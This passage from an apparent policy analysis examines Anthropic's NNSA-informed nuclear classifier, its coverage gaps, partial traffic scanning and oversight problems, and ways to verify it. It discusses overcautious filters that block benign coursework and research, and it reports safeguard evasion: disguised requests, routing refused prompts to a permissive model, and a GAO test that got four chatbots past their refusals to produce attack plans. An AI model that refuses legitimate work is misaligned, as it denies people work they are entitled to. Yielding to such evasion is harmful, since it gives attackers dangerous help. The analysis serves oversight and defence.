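A single percentage could also mislead, because some requests are much more dangerous than others. If the list covered 95% of dangerous requests but omitted the few that would save a weapon builder the most time, the figure would overstate the protection. This is a particular risk when people without clearance can read the list, because the NNSA is probably least willing to write down the details that matter most. Broad wording would help, and the agency may well have used it.

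Coverage can fall even if nobody changes the list, because newer models may give useful answers to requests that were once harmless. Neither party has announced a schedule for updating the list.

Public cases from biology show how a classifier's coverage can have gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude for state-supported work on venoms and toxins that could have led to either medicines or weapons. The company's biological classifier let most of this work through "by design", because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were studying new compounds. Even an excellent detection rate on its intended subject would not have made the classifier stop this work. Anthropic found the cases by other means and banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where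 it does not offer the service.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge has good and bad uses. It now thinks that only users it has vetted should have access to its models' most advanced abilities in biology. The same problem arises in nuclear engineering, because people who run enrichment plants for power stations and people who want material for a bomb have many of the same questions.

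### Traffic that the classifier does not see

A classifier also misses every conversation it does not scan. In August 2025 the nuclear classifier was monitoring only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic did not publish the percentage. If it was 10%, and coverage was 80%, the chance of catching a given dangerous conversation would have been about 7.6% (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.948).

That is less alarming than it looks, because designing a weapon would take many conversations. If Anthropic monitors a random sample of conversations and the classifier's mistakes are independent, someone who has 50 conversations about subjects on the list has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. But someone who asks only about subjects missing from the list might never be flagged, however many conversations they have.

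The failure could also be accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Accuracy tests would not reveal such a lapse, because they only measure how a classifier performs when it is switched on. A similar lapse in the nuclear classifier might never become public, since the risk reports don't cover nuclear weapons.

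Anthropic also did not report how well the nuclear classifier resists people who deliberately disguise their requests. The company described the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and it published no count from the surprise test by its red teamers. When Kumar and colleagues tested models' refusals, they found that disguise can matter a great deal. The 94.8% figure therefore applies to people who ask more or less openly. It can't be assumed to hold for a state weapons programme, whose staff would have the time and motive to hide what they were doing.

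### The classifier since 2025

Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards and the test preliminary. It appears to have published no figures since, and the public cannot tell whether the classifier now covers all of Claude's traffic, still covers part of it, or has been replaced.

When Anthropic announced the classifier, its Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 2.2, which set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tied them to required safeguards. A nuclear classifier fitted that policy. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy retained a commitment to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these classifiers among the measures that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do.

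Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, is more specific. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, along with red teaming, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and continuing checks for new ways around the safeguards. It makes no such promise for nuclear weapons, so under this policy it could weaken or switch off the nuclear classifier without breaking a commitment.

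Anthropic might also not have to disclose changes to the nuclear classifier. The same policy requires it to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports, or to report any noteworthy changes, but this requirement would cover the classifier only if a risk report described it.

The nuclear classifier may still be running. Anthropic's September 2026 system card mentions biology and cybersecurity only as examples of subjects in which Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards, and the company would have little reason to remove a working filter that rarely affects ordinary users. But the physicist is relying on an August 2025 test of a classifier that may have changed since then, and the models it monitors have changed.

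Anthropic's misuse report from the same month includes no nuclear cases, so it doesn't show the classifier at work. The report covers seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Perhaps nobody tried to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons, which would be unsurprising because few people could use the answers. But the report presents only the most notable cases, and Anthropic might have passed a nuclear case to the government without publishing it. The classifier could also have missed one. The absence of nuclear cases is therefore weak evidence that there were few obvious attempts, and almost no evidence about subtle ones.

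### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic shared its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, hoping to let any AI developer build similar safeguards with the NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. More than a year after the August 2025 announcement, no other developer appears to have said publicly that it uses Anthropic's classifier or the NNSA's list. Some may be using them without saying so, since a company might not want to advertise how it monitors nuclear conversations.

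Building a classifier from a list is routine for a large AI company, so the spokesperson was probably right about the engineering, but the rest is harder to copy. Because the list is controlled, another developer would presumably need the NNSA's permission to have it, and would need the agency's experts to check its labels. It would also need its own tests, because the 94.8% detection rate for Anthropic's classifier would not carry over to one another company built from the same list, or even to the same classifier used on different users' conversations.

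The number of companies that adopt such a filter matters because people can switch chatbots. Anthropic's misuse report describes a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude would have refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. If only Claude has a filter, a determined user may similarly switch to another company's chatbot or to an open-weight model.

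If every developer built its filter from the same list, anything the NNSA had left out would be missing from every filter. Separate lists would be less likely to share the same gaps, but developers without classified knowledge would have to write theirs from public sources and could not tell which of their additions mattered.

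## The trust placed in those who define the danger

If the NNSA left a dangerous topic off its list, almost nobody outside the government would know. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists raised this problem in Gault's October 2025 WIRED article, warning that classification puts a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into the classifiers. The Federation is not a neutral party, since one of its aims is to "illuminate government secrecy practices", according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). But Stephenson's concern applies even if the NNSA acts in good faith, because honest experts also overlook things and few people are in a position to correct them here.

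### Three powers in one agency

The NNSA chose the risk indicators for the nuclear filter, judged whether the classifier had labelled the test prompts correctly, and has a large say in what the public hears about the work.

In many kinds of testing, one group decides what to test for and another writes the test, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The NNSA's list and the test probably have the same gaps, so a topic missing from the list would not lower the score.

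Axios reported in November 2024 that the findings of the NNSA's pilot remained undisclosed because they were sensitive. Any detailed finding would probably be sensitive, whether good or bad, so the secrecy alone isn't a sign of trouble. But the agency that decides what is too sensitive to release would also look bad if its list had a serious gap.

Anthropic wrote the test prompts, runs the classifier, and decides how much traffic to scan and what happens to a flagged user. It can also publish anything that is neither secret nor controlled. The NNSA in turn has to trust that the classifier it checked is the one Anthropic runs.

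### Dangerous topics left out

Weapons scientists who did not write the list are the people most likely to notice a missing topic. They could compare the list with what they know, or ask a copy of Claude dangerous questions in a classified environment. But they could report a gap only inside the government, unless officials agreed to pass some version of what they found to Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff have read the list, so they could notice some omissions. An engineer who knew some nuclear physics might see that it skipped a well-known stage of weapons work, but not that it left out a detail that has never been public. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy 2026) calls for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's fields. That would help developers notice when the list omits something in the open literature, but not when it omits something secret.

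An honest user who received a dangerous answer would probably not recognise it as dangerous. A weapon builder might, but would have good reason not to report it.

Other safety systems are improved after accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and airlines change their procedures. But a missing risk indicator might never cause a visible accident. If a foreign weapons programme finished a year early, it would be very hard to trace this to a chatbot, and even harder to trace it to an indicator missing from a list in Washington. An omission could therefore go uncorrected for years.

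The NNSA may also have deliberately left some topics off the list because people without clearance were going to read it. Anthropic's engineers would need to know about any gaps to make up for them with other safeguards, and it is not public whether the agency told them.

### Harmless topics included

A list can also be too broad. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering. It might also refuse questions from journalists and arms control researchers. A researcher who asks how quickly a country could produce enough material for a weapon is asking a standard policy question, but a planner in that country would ask it too.

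Anthropic is the most likely to notice this failure, because it sees the flags. It found and corrected the false alarms about the Middle East without help from the public. If a flag leads only to a review, the user never learns of it, which may worry a journalist whose questions hint at what a source has said. If the system blocks the reply, the user sees a refusal but can't tell whether the cause was the NNSA's list, the model's own training or a mistake.

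The physicist could investigate this failure herself, without clearance and without much legal risk. She could write a few thousand harmless questions about reactors, medicine and treaties, ask Claude each one, and count the refusals. She could not tell from the count which safeguard was responsible, and it would not include flags that did not block a reply. But a high refusal rate would be good evidence that a safeguard was too broad, and she could publish every question.

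NNSA officials might one day have to answer for leaving a dangerous topic off the list, but they will probably never hear from the students affected if they include a harmless one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to a list that is too broad, because it loses customers if its filters interfere with ordinary work. That incentive is probably weak for nuclear subjects, since few customers ask about them.

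Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off in other fields. Its September 2026 system card says that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic also describes a programme that lifts some restrictions for vetted life scientists, and plans one for cybersecurity. The card names no equivalent for nuclear engineers or arms control researchers. If the nuclear classifier did block their work, they would have no published way to have the restrictions lifted. Because they could not read the indicators, they also could not argue that a particular one was unreasonable.

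### A list shaped by interest

The NNSA might include or omit topics for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, it could include questions about accidents at its own plants, which would flag people looking into its safety record. Federal rules forbid officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but the list is controlled, not classified. No published rule appears to limit which topics the NNSA may put on it. There is no evidence that the agency has abused this freedom, but outsiders cannot find out whether it has.

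#### The laboratories as customers

The NNSA's laboratories use the products that the agency tests. Claude was available to staff across Lawrence Livermore. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the NNSA's three main weapons laboratories. Anthropic has also joined the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme that combines AI with the government's supercomputers and decades of experimental data. The company says the partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

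An agency that relies on a product has reason to want it to be safe, but also reason not to disclose that it isn't. If NNSA testers found that a model gave serious help to weapon builders, the finding would embarrass the laboratories that had adopted it and might delay the laboratories' projects. The testers may work in separate offices from the laboratory scientists who use Claude and never discuss it with them, but a hospital would not normally let the department that wants to buy a new drug run the only trial and keep the results secret.

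AI companies have an interest in this relationship too. In the article that revealed the pilot, Axios reported that they were racing to win government contracts. In August 2025, six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of eleven former senators and officials, including former leaders of the Energy Department. Their experience would help any company that works with the NNSA, but their connections might make it awkward for the company to say publicly that the agency's list was poor.

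Money alone is unlikely to have kept Anthropic quiet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company's Defense Department contract was worth up to $200 million, and its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. The contract's maximum value was therefore less than half a percent of a year's revenue. But the government can affect a company in other ways. Some defence contractors reportedly stopped using Claude after the February 2026 order, and Anthropic told the courts that the government's actions were harming it irreparably.

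In Gault's article, Khlaaf also questions whether these partnerships should give private companies access to such sensitive national security data at all. According to the published account, the classifier project gave Anthropic rather little of it. Her concern applies more to the laboratories' everyday use of AI, where scientists may give a model the details of their work. Running the model on the government's own machines reduces that risk but makes the government more dependent on the company that supplies the model.

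#### Political interest

In 2026 two courts considered whether officials had used national security as a pretext. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

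The August ruling shows that officials can misuse a security judgment, although neither ruling concerned the NNSA or suggests that politics influenced the risk indicators, which predate the dispute. Anthropic could establish the misuse because it knew about the designation, could afford to sue, and could put its case to a judge. A student whose conversation is flagged because of a badly chosen indicator has none of these advantages.

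On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity concern that Anthropic did not think warranted the restriction. The company took both models offline for everyone until the department relented on 30 June, according to Newsday (2026). The restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts. Combs (2026) raised one suspicion in the headline *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, while others thought the aim was to keep Mythos away from the Chinese government. Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these explanations, although in this case the restriction was public.

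Anthropic's staff would be able to see an indicator with a political or institutional purpose, and might wonder why it was there. Congressional committees that oversee the NNSA, or the DOE's inspector general, could also ask to see the list. It is not publicly known whether any of them has done so.

### When the government withdraws its help

The filter also depends on the government's continued cooperation, which broke down in 2026. Anthropic had asked that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. According to a Washington Post account that Salem cites, the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

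President Trump's order followed on 27 February, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies, and the DOE began reviewing Anthropic's contracts. On 2 March, Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The table gives the legal position as of mid-October, based on the Congressional Research Service's account.

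| Government action | Who had to comply | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies, including the DOE | The California judge temporarily blocked it on 26 March |
| First supply chain designation, and an order to defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic | The Defense Department and its contractors | The same judge struck down both on 27 August |
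| Second supply chain designation, under a different law | The Defense Department | The Washington appeals court upheld it on 25 September |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June |

The surviving designation covers the Defense Department's systems. The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so the designation does not directly stop it from testing Claude. The President's order does not stop it either, as long as the March ruling stands, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no later decision reviving the order. After that ruling, the agency that runs the government's central purchasing schedule put Anthropic back on it, so at least one civilian agency reversed course. The NNSA may have done the same, but no court has ordered it to test Claude, and it could have let the work lapse without breaking any rule.

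Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the tests stopped, resumed or never paused. The NNSA seems to have last commented publicly in March, in its statement about the contract review. Questioning a model is a way of using it, so the President's order, read literally, banned the tests for at least the four weeks before the judge blocked the order. The DOE might have read the order more narrowly, as a ban on buying and relying on Anthropic's products.

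After a break, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, because it owns the classifier and already has the list. Secret red teaming would stop immediately, and the list would slowly go out of date as Anthropic released more capable models.

The National Security Agency (NSA), a separate intelligence agency within the Defense Department, is a clearer case of a security agency losing access to a model. Parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By August the NSA had a leading role in the government's new programme for testing AI models, and one of its top officials wanted access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The government was thus removing a company's models from some of its systems while seeking more access to such models for testing.

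This help can also lapse without a dispute. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the NNSA planned to send home about 1,400 staff and keep fewer than 400 at work, according to a CNN report carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so some testing might have continued. But an agency with a fifth of its federal staff would probably have put protecting weapons and material ahead of checking a chatbot's labels.

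Both partners would notice a withdrawal at once, but neither has to tell anyone. The NNSA does not publish a test schedule that outsiders could check. Anthropic's current safety policy does not cover nuclear weapons, so the company might not have to report the loss of its nuclear partner. The February break became public because the President announced it on social media. A quieter withdrawal could go unnoticed by the public for years, while people kept citing the August 2025 announcement as evidence that the government was checking Claude.

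### The 2026 order on cyber capabilities

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a similar problem with its classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The order does not publicly define a "covered frontier model", the kind of model for which the government can ask a participating developer for early access.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists argued that letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and apply it, "with no outside validation", makes the framework less credible, and proposed adding independent assessors. It also objected that the order sets no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations given early access to the most advanced models. Without a published standard, a company that loses this status cannot easily show that the decision was wrong.

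The criticism applies even more strongly to the nuclear filter in one respect, because outsiders know about the division of work between Anthropic and the NNSA mainly from a company blog post. The order at least sets out publicly who decides what, which is how the Federation could identify the problem.

The nuclear arrangement has less direct consequences, however, because a mistaken nuclear indicator affects individual conversations, while a mistaken cyber designation could delay a model's release to its first partners. Outside experts on hacking are also easier to find, because many work for private companies and publish their research. Few people outside the government's weapons complex have the knowledge to assess the nuclear list independently.

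In August 2026 some members of Congress also attacked the administration's AI safety strategy as "ad-hoc". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports this criticism and describes the White House and AI companies working together on secret safety measures. Two days earlier the White House had finalised its voluntary cyber tests, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report the results. The NSA official who wanted access to all models did not name the companies taking part.

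Some of this secrecy is hard to justify. A hacker would learn very little from a list of participating companies or a description of how testers report their results. Likewise, someone building a nuclear weapon would learn nothing useful from knowing whether the NNSA had tested Claude Fable 5.1, and in which month, but the physicist would learn whether the arrangement still exists.

### The case for trusting the NNSA

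There are good reasons for leaving most of this power with the NNSA. A published list of risk indicators would show the people it is meant to stop which subjects the government considers important, and they could reword their questions to avoid the indicators. A common objection to secrecy among security experts is weaker for nuclear weapons than for software. They argue that attackers eventually discover how a system works and that defenders can then repair it. A software company can fix a published flaw within days, but nobody can make a design fact useless once a hostile state has learned it.

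The industry is also cautious about publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that material about AI and the creation of nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so the Forum has experts review such material before releasing it. The Forum's members would benefit from publishing good results, which makes their caution more persuasive.

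The NNSA also knows things that nobody else in the US does. A list that Anthropic wrote from public sources would have been easier for outsiders to examine but probably worse at catching weapon builders. The agency's interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons also largely matches the public's. Preventing it is part of the agency's job, and it has nothing obvious to gain from helping a foreign programme get past a filter.

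The arrangement also has some checks. The company's engineers can read the list, so people outside the government know what the filter is meant to detect. If an indicator covered ordinary coursework or criticism of the agency, the engineers could question it or leave it out. No law requires a developer to use the list, and Anthropic's willingness to fight the Defense Department in court suggests that it would not accept every demand from an official. Developers can add topics that the NNSA left out, and people who dislike one company's filter can use another company's model.

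These arguments are convincing against publishing the list but less so against dividing the three powers, because one group of cleared people could write a list and another could judge it without either releasing a secret. The engineers' access helps them most in spotting topics that should not be on the list. The engineers can't judge whether the list omits a secret topic, which is the more dangerous mistake.

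Voluntary adoption protects developers from an overbearing agency, but it also lets a developer ignore the danger altogether. Users did not volunteer in the same sense, since most people who type a question into Claude have never heard of the NNSA's list and could not find out what is on it.

### Developers and users outside the United States

People outside the US who use Claude depend on the NNSA's judgment but have no representatives in Congress who could question it. Their conversations may also be more likely to cause false alarms. Some countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium for power stations, which the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons allows under inspection. An engineer there may have the same questions as an American engineer at a similar plant. Nothing public suggests that the indicators or the classifier treat foreign interest in enrichment as suspicious,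 but if they did, the engineer abroad could be wrongly flagged, and only Anthropic would see the pattern.

Foreign developers may be unable to get the NNSA's list. The agency could hardly give it to a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, because it would show a rival government what American experts worry about. Sharing it with a company in a friendly country might be possible, but would presumably need official approval. Developers in nuclear-armed countries could ask their own governments for help, as Mistral could in France, which has its own weapons scientists. Most other countries have no such experts, though the Swiss team behind Apertus at least had Spiez Lab.

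Britain is the most likely source of a second opinion. It has its own nuclear weapons and has exchanged weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. It also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. British weapons scientists could in principle write their own dangerous questions and see whether an American filter caught them.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given as "because they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern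 is reasonable for models that are very good at hacking, but the request means that British testers might not see a model until shortly before its release, or after it, when a warning would be less useful.

The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further, applying to every foreign national, including those living in the US. According to the Congressional Research Service, they reportedly led other countries to renew efforts to rely less on American technology. If those efforts succeed, more people will use models from developers that have never seen the NNSA's list.

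## Ways to check the safeguards without releasing the secrets

The NNSA could let someone else check its list of risk indicators while keeping the list secret. Governments already audit secret programmes, and physicists have worked out how an inspector could verify a nuclear warhead without learning its design. None of these methods would let the university physicist read the test questions, but several would give her more reason to believe a result than a company's announcement does.

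### Cleared independent assessors

The government could give a second group of experts access to the secrets. Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed this for the secret cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 in an October 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Department would pick assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors examine cloud services for government use.

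This protects the assessors from the developers' influence but not from the government's influence, which matters more in the nuclear case. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three main weapons laboratories, are themselves federally funded research centres sponsored by the NNSA. If the government told the NNSA to appoint such a centre, the agency could choose a laboratory that it pays and that uses the AI products under test. Liu's candidates have other sponsors, but Liu chose them for their record in AI and cybersecurity, and probably few of their staff have designed a weapon.

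A Defense Department centre could instead run the assessment and hire retired weapons scientists to do the grading. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that these centres can compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices cannot. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, offers a precedent. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium parts in US warheads would last, and the NNSA released an unclassified summary.

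Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests and assessing robustness with independent methods. Confirmation, which means checking how staff ran the tests and whether the conclusions follow, would catch careless grading or an overconfident summary. But assessors who worked only from the NNSA's questions would miss whatever the NNSA had missed. To estimate coverage, they would have to write their own dangerous requests before seeing the list. If they wrote 100 and the list covered 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would be about 71% to 87%, provided the requests were a fair sample. They could publish that range without revealing the requests.

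Every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The public would also have to trust the DOE, which controls access to Restricted Data, not to punish a critical assessor by withdrawing that access.

Anthropic has begun to open its part of the work to outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators with expertise and no equity in the company they evaluate. Such a team could find out how much traffic the nuclear classifier scans, or whether Anthropic trained and tested the classifier on the same prompts. Employee-like access would not let the team check the secret red teaming, because Anthropic's own employees do not see the details.

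### A second laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two US laboratories that design nuclear explosives, have long reviewed each other's weapons work. The last US nuclear test was in 1992, so the laboratories can no longer settle a disagreement about a weapon by testing it. Instead, scientists at one laboratory can run their own calculations and challenge the other's results where they differ.

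The same rivalry could improve the risk indicators. If both laboratories listed dangerous topics without consulting each other, the overlap would give a rough idea of how many topics both had missed. Suppose Los Alamos listed 100 topics and Livermore 90, with 75 on both lists. Los Alamos would have found 75 of Livermore's 90 topics, or 83%. If it found the same share of all dangerous topics, there would be about 120 in total:

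100 × 90 ÷ 75 = 120

The combined list would contain 115 topics, so about five would still be missing. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a topic more likely to be on the other. Scientists at the two laboratories have similar training and would tend to overlook the same obscure topics, so the real number missing would probably be higher.

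This check would spread the secrets less than any other, because the people involved already work with them, and it would be quick to arrange. But both laboratories belong to the NNSA's weapons complex, so an outsider would have to trust that their professional rivalry was stronger than their shared interest in protecting the agency's reputation. The outsider would also have to trust the NNSA to act on what they found.

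### An audit for Congress

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four chatbots without telling the companies that make them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the tests. Investigators picked the four most used platforms, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. Neither scenario was nuclear or radiological.

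All four chatbots produced a plan with specific targets in under 12 hours. Each of them at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but each time the investigators got round the safeguards with common techniques. To find out whether the plans would work, GAO agreed with experts on which parts it could safely check, and used research, surveillance and interviews. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander in a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

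GAO tested each chatbot only once, which shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Four successes in four attempts would put the rate above about 47% if all four chatbots were equally vulnerable, but there is no particular reason to think they were. GAO also found that the information was not new, and that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, GAO would have needed a comparison group using only a search engine, as in Amazon's smuggling trial.

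FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. The company's representatives pointed out that the model had given benign answers to a third of the prompts, refused another third, and responded to others by redirecting the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, replied that his team still "got the nefarious information that we were after". A safeguard can therefore handle most prompts correctly and still fail to stop the person writing them. The nuclear classifier's 94.8% is also a share of prompts. Someone who asks many questions will almost certainly trigger the classifier, but GAO's investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms and still finished their plans.

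GAO withheld the prompts and recipes and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan, although it gave companies their results on request. Readers know that every company's safeguards failed, but they cannot use the report to choose a safer chatbot. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. GAO tested only two models on each scenario, so a published ranking would have meant little.

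In some ways GAO is well placed to run a nuclear version. It already audits the NNSA, has staff with clearances, and answers to Congress rather than the agency. A covert test also covers the whole product, including the account monitoring that the NNSA's tests probably miss. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the November report, is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress and could ask for a follow-up.

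However, the investigators could use only unclassified prompts on a public chatbot, and a correct answer to a weapon design question would put Restricted Data on a commercial server. GAO would also need weapons scientists to grade the answers, and most of them work for the agency it would be checking. A nuclear audit would therefore work best with retired scientists as graders, or at least with graders who had no part in writing the NNSA's list.

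### Reports with a classified annex

The NNSA could also write its findings in two parts, one for the public and one for people with clearance. The public part is much more credible if someone independent has read both and can confirm that the two agree.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not cover nuclear weapons, but it shows how outsiders can check a company's report without its secrets being released. Anthropic published a redacted version and showed METR an internal one. METR reviewed two parts of the report on different terms. For one part, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and they kept all their conclusions.

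Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on better terms. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR also had extensive internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see where the two disagree without seeing the private evidence.

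Redacted reports can contain bad news. The August document disclosed the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters and, as The Next Web reported, downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. But readers cannot judge a passage that has been removed. The contents list of Anthropic's February risk report includes an appendix marked only as redacted, without its title. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where their conclusions relied on such evidence.

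A nuclear version would need a cleared reviewer with the same right to say that something had been removed and whether it mattered. That right would be harder to secure, because Anthropic can waive its own confidentiality, but a reviewer would still be bound by the Atomic Energy Act. The DOE might also object that disclosing a removal hints at a bad result. The NNSA should write the public part as a separate document from the start, in case the DOE classifies the full report by compilation, which would rule out a redacted version.

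The choice of reviewer matters too. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has had to approve the external reviewers the company selects. For a nuclear report, a congressional committee or the DOE's inspector general could approve the reviewer.

The main benefit to the physicist would be knowing that officials could not present a bad result as a good one. In the earlier calculation, her estimate after a clean announcement would then be 9.5% instead of 15.2%. The estimate would fall further if the reviewer could state in the public part that the test was strong.

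### Unclassified substitute tasks

The physicist could avoid secrets by testing a related skill. She might give a chatbot difficult problems from astrophysics or jet engine design, where experts already know the answers, and use the score to estimate how much the chatbot could help a weapon builder. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that testing chatbots for nuclear risks is difficult because harmful knowledge is harder to separate out than it is in biology or chemistry. A substitute test would avoid this problem, as long as its scores rose and fell with the dangerous ability.

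That works only if the problems are hard enough to distinguish between current models. The answers must also not be in the training data, or the test would measure memory. And the problems must require whatever skill limits a real weapon builder. If weapon builders mostly get stuck on failed experiments, a test of calculation would overstate the danger from a model that calculates well but can't work out why an experiment failed.

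Only someone with access to the secret test can confirm the link between the two tests. The NNSA could run a range of models through both and look for a substitute score below which no model gave serious help. It would need many models, because if only 12 scored below 60 and none was dangerous, up to about 22% of similar models could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. Once the NNSA had enough evidence, it could publish only the cutoff score. Anyone could then run the substitute test on a new model, including an open-weight one, and a score above the cutoff would be a reason to ask for a secret test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a similar division between secret and public parts for the government's AI reviews, with classified red teaming and a public measure of computing power or capability that shows developers whether they face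 a review.

The link between performance on public problems and success in weapon design may itself be classified. If the government confirmed that one kind of problem predicts success and another does not, a foreign weapons programme would learn which skills to hire for, so the DOE could classify the link by association. Mixing many kinds of problems and publishing only a total score would be safer, though the total would probably predict less well. A developer could also train its model on the public problems, which would raise the score without making the model any more dangerous.

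Substitutes of this kind measure a model's ability rather than its safeguards, because a nuclear filter should ignore a question about jet engines. A different exercise could test how the filter was made. One team would invent a harmless set of secrets, such as the workings of an imaginary machine, and write a list of risk indicators that describes the subject without giving the secrets away. A developer would build a classifier from that list. A separate team that also knew the secrets would then write questions that reveal them and count how many the classifier missed. The organisers could publish everything, including what the list left out. Outsiders would get a first estimate of how much coverage tends to be lost when a list has to leave out secrets, though the NNSA's own list could be better or worse.

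### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Arms control inspectors have a problem much like the physicist's. If a country promises to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors want to know that the objects it delivers are real warheads, but the country will not let them see the design. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a solution in *Nature* that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

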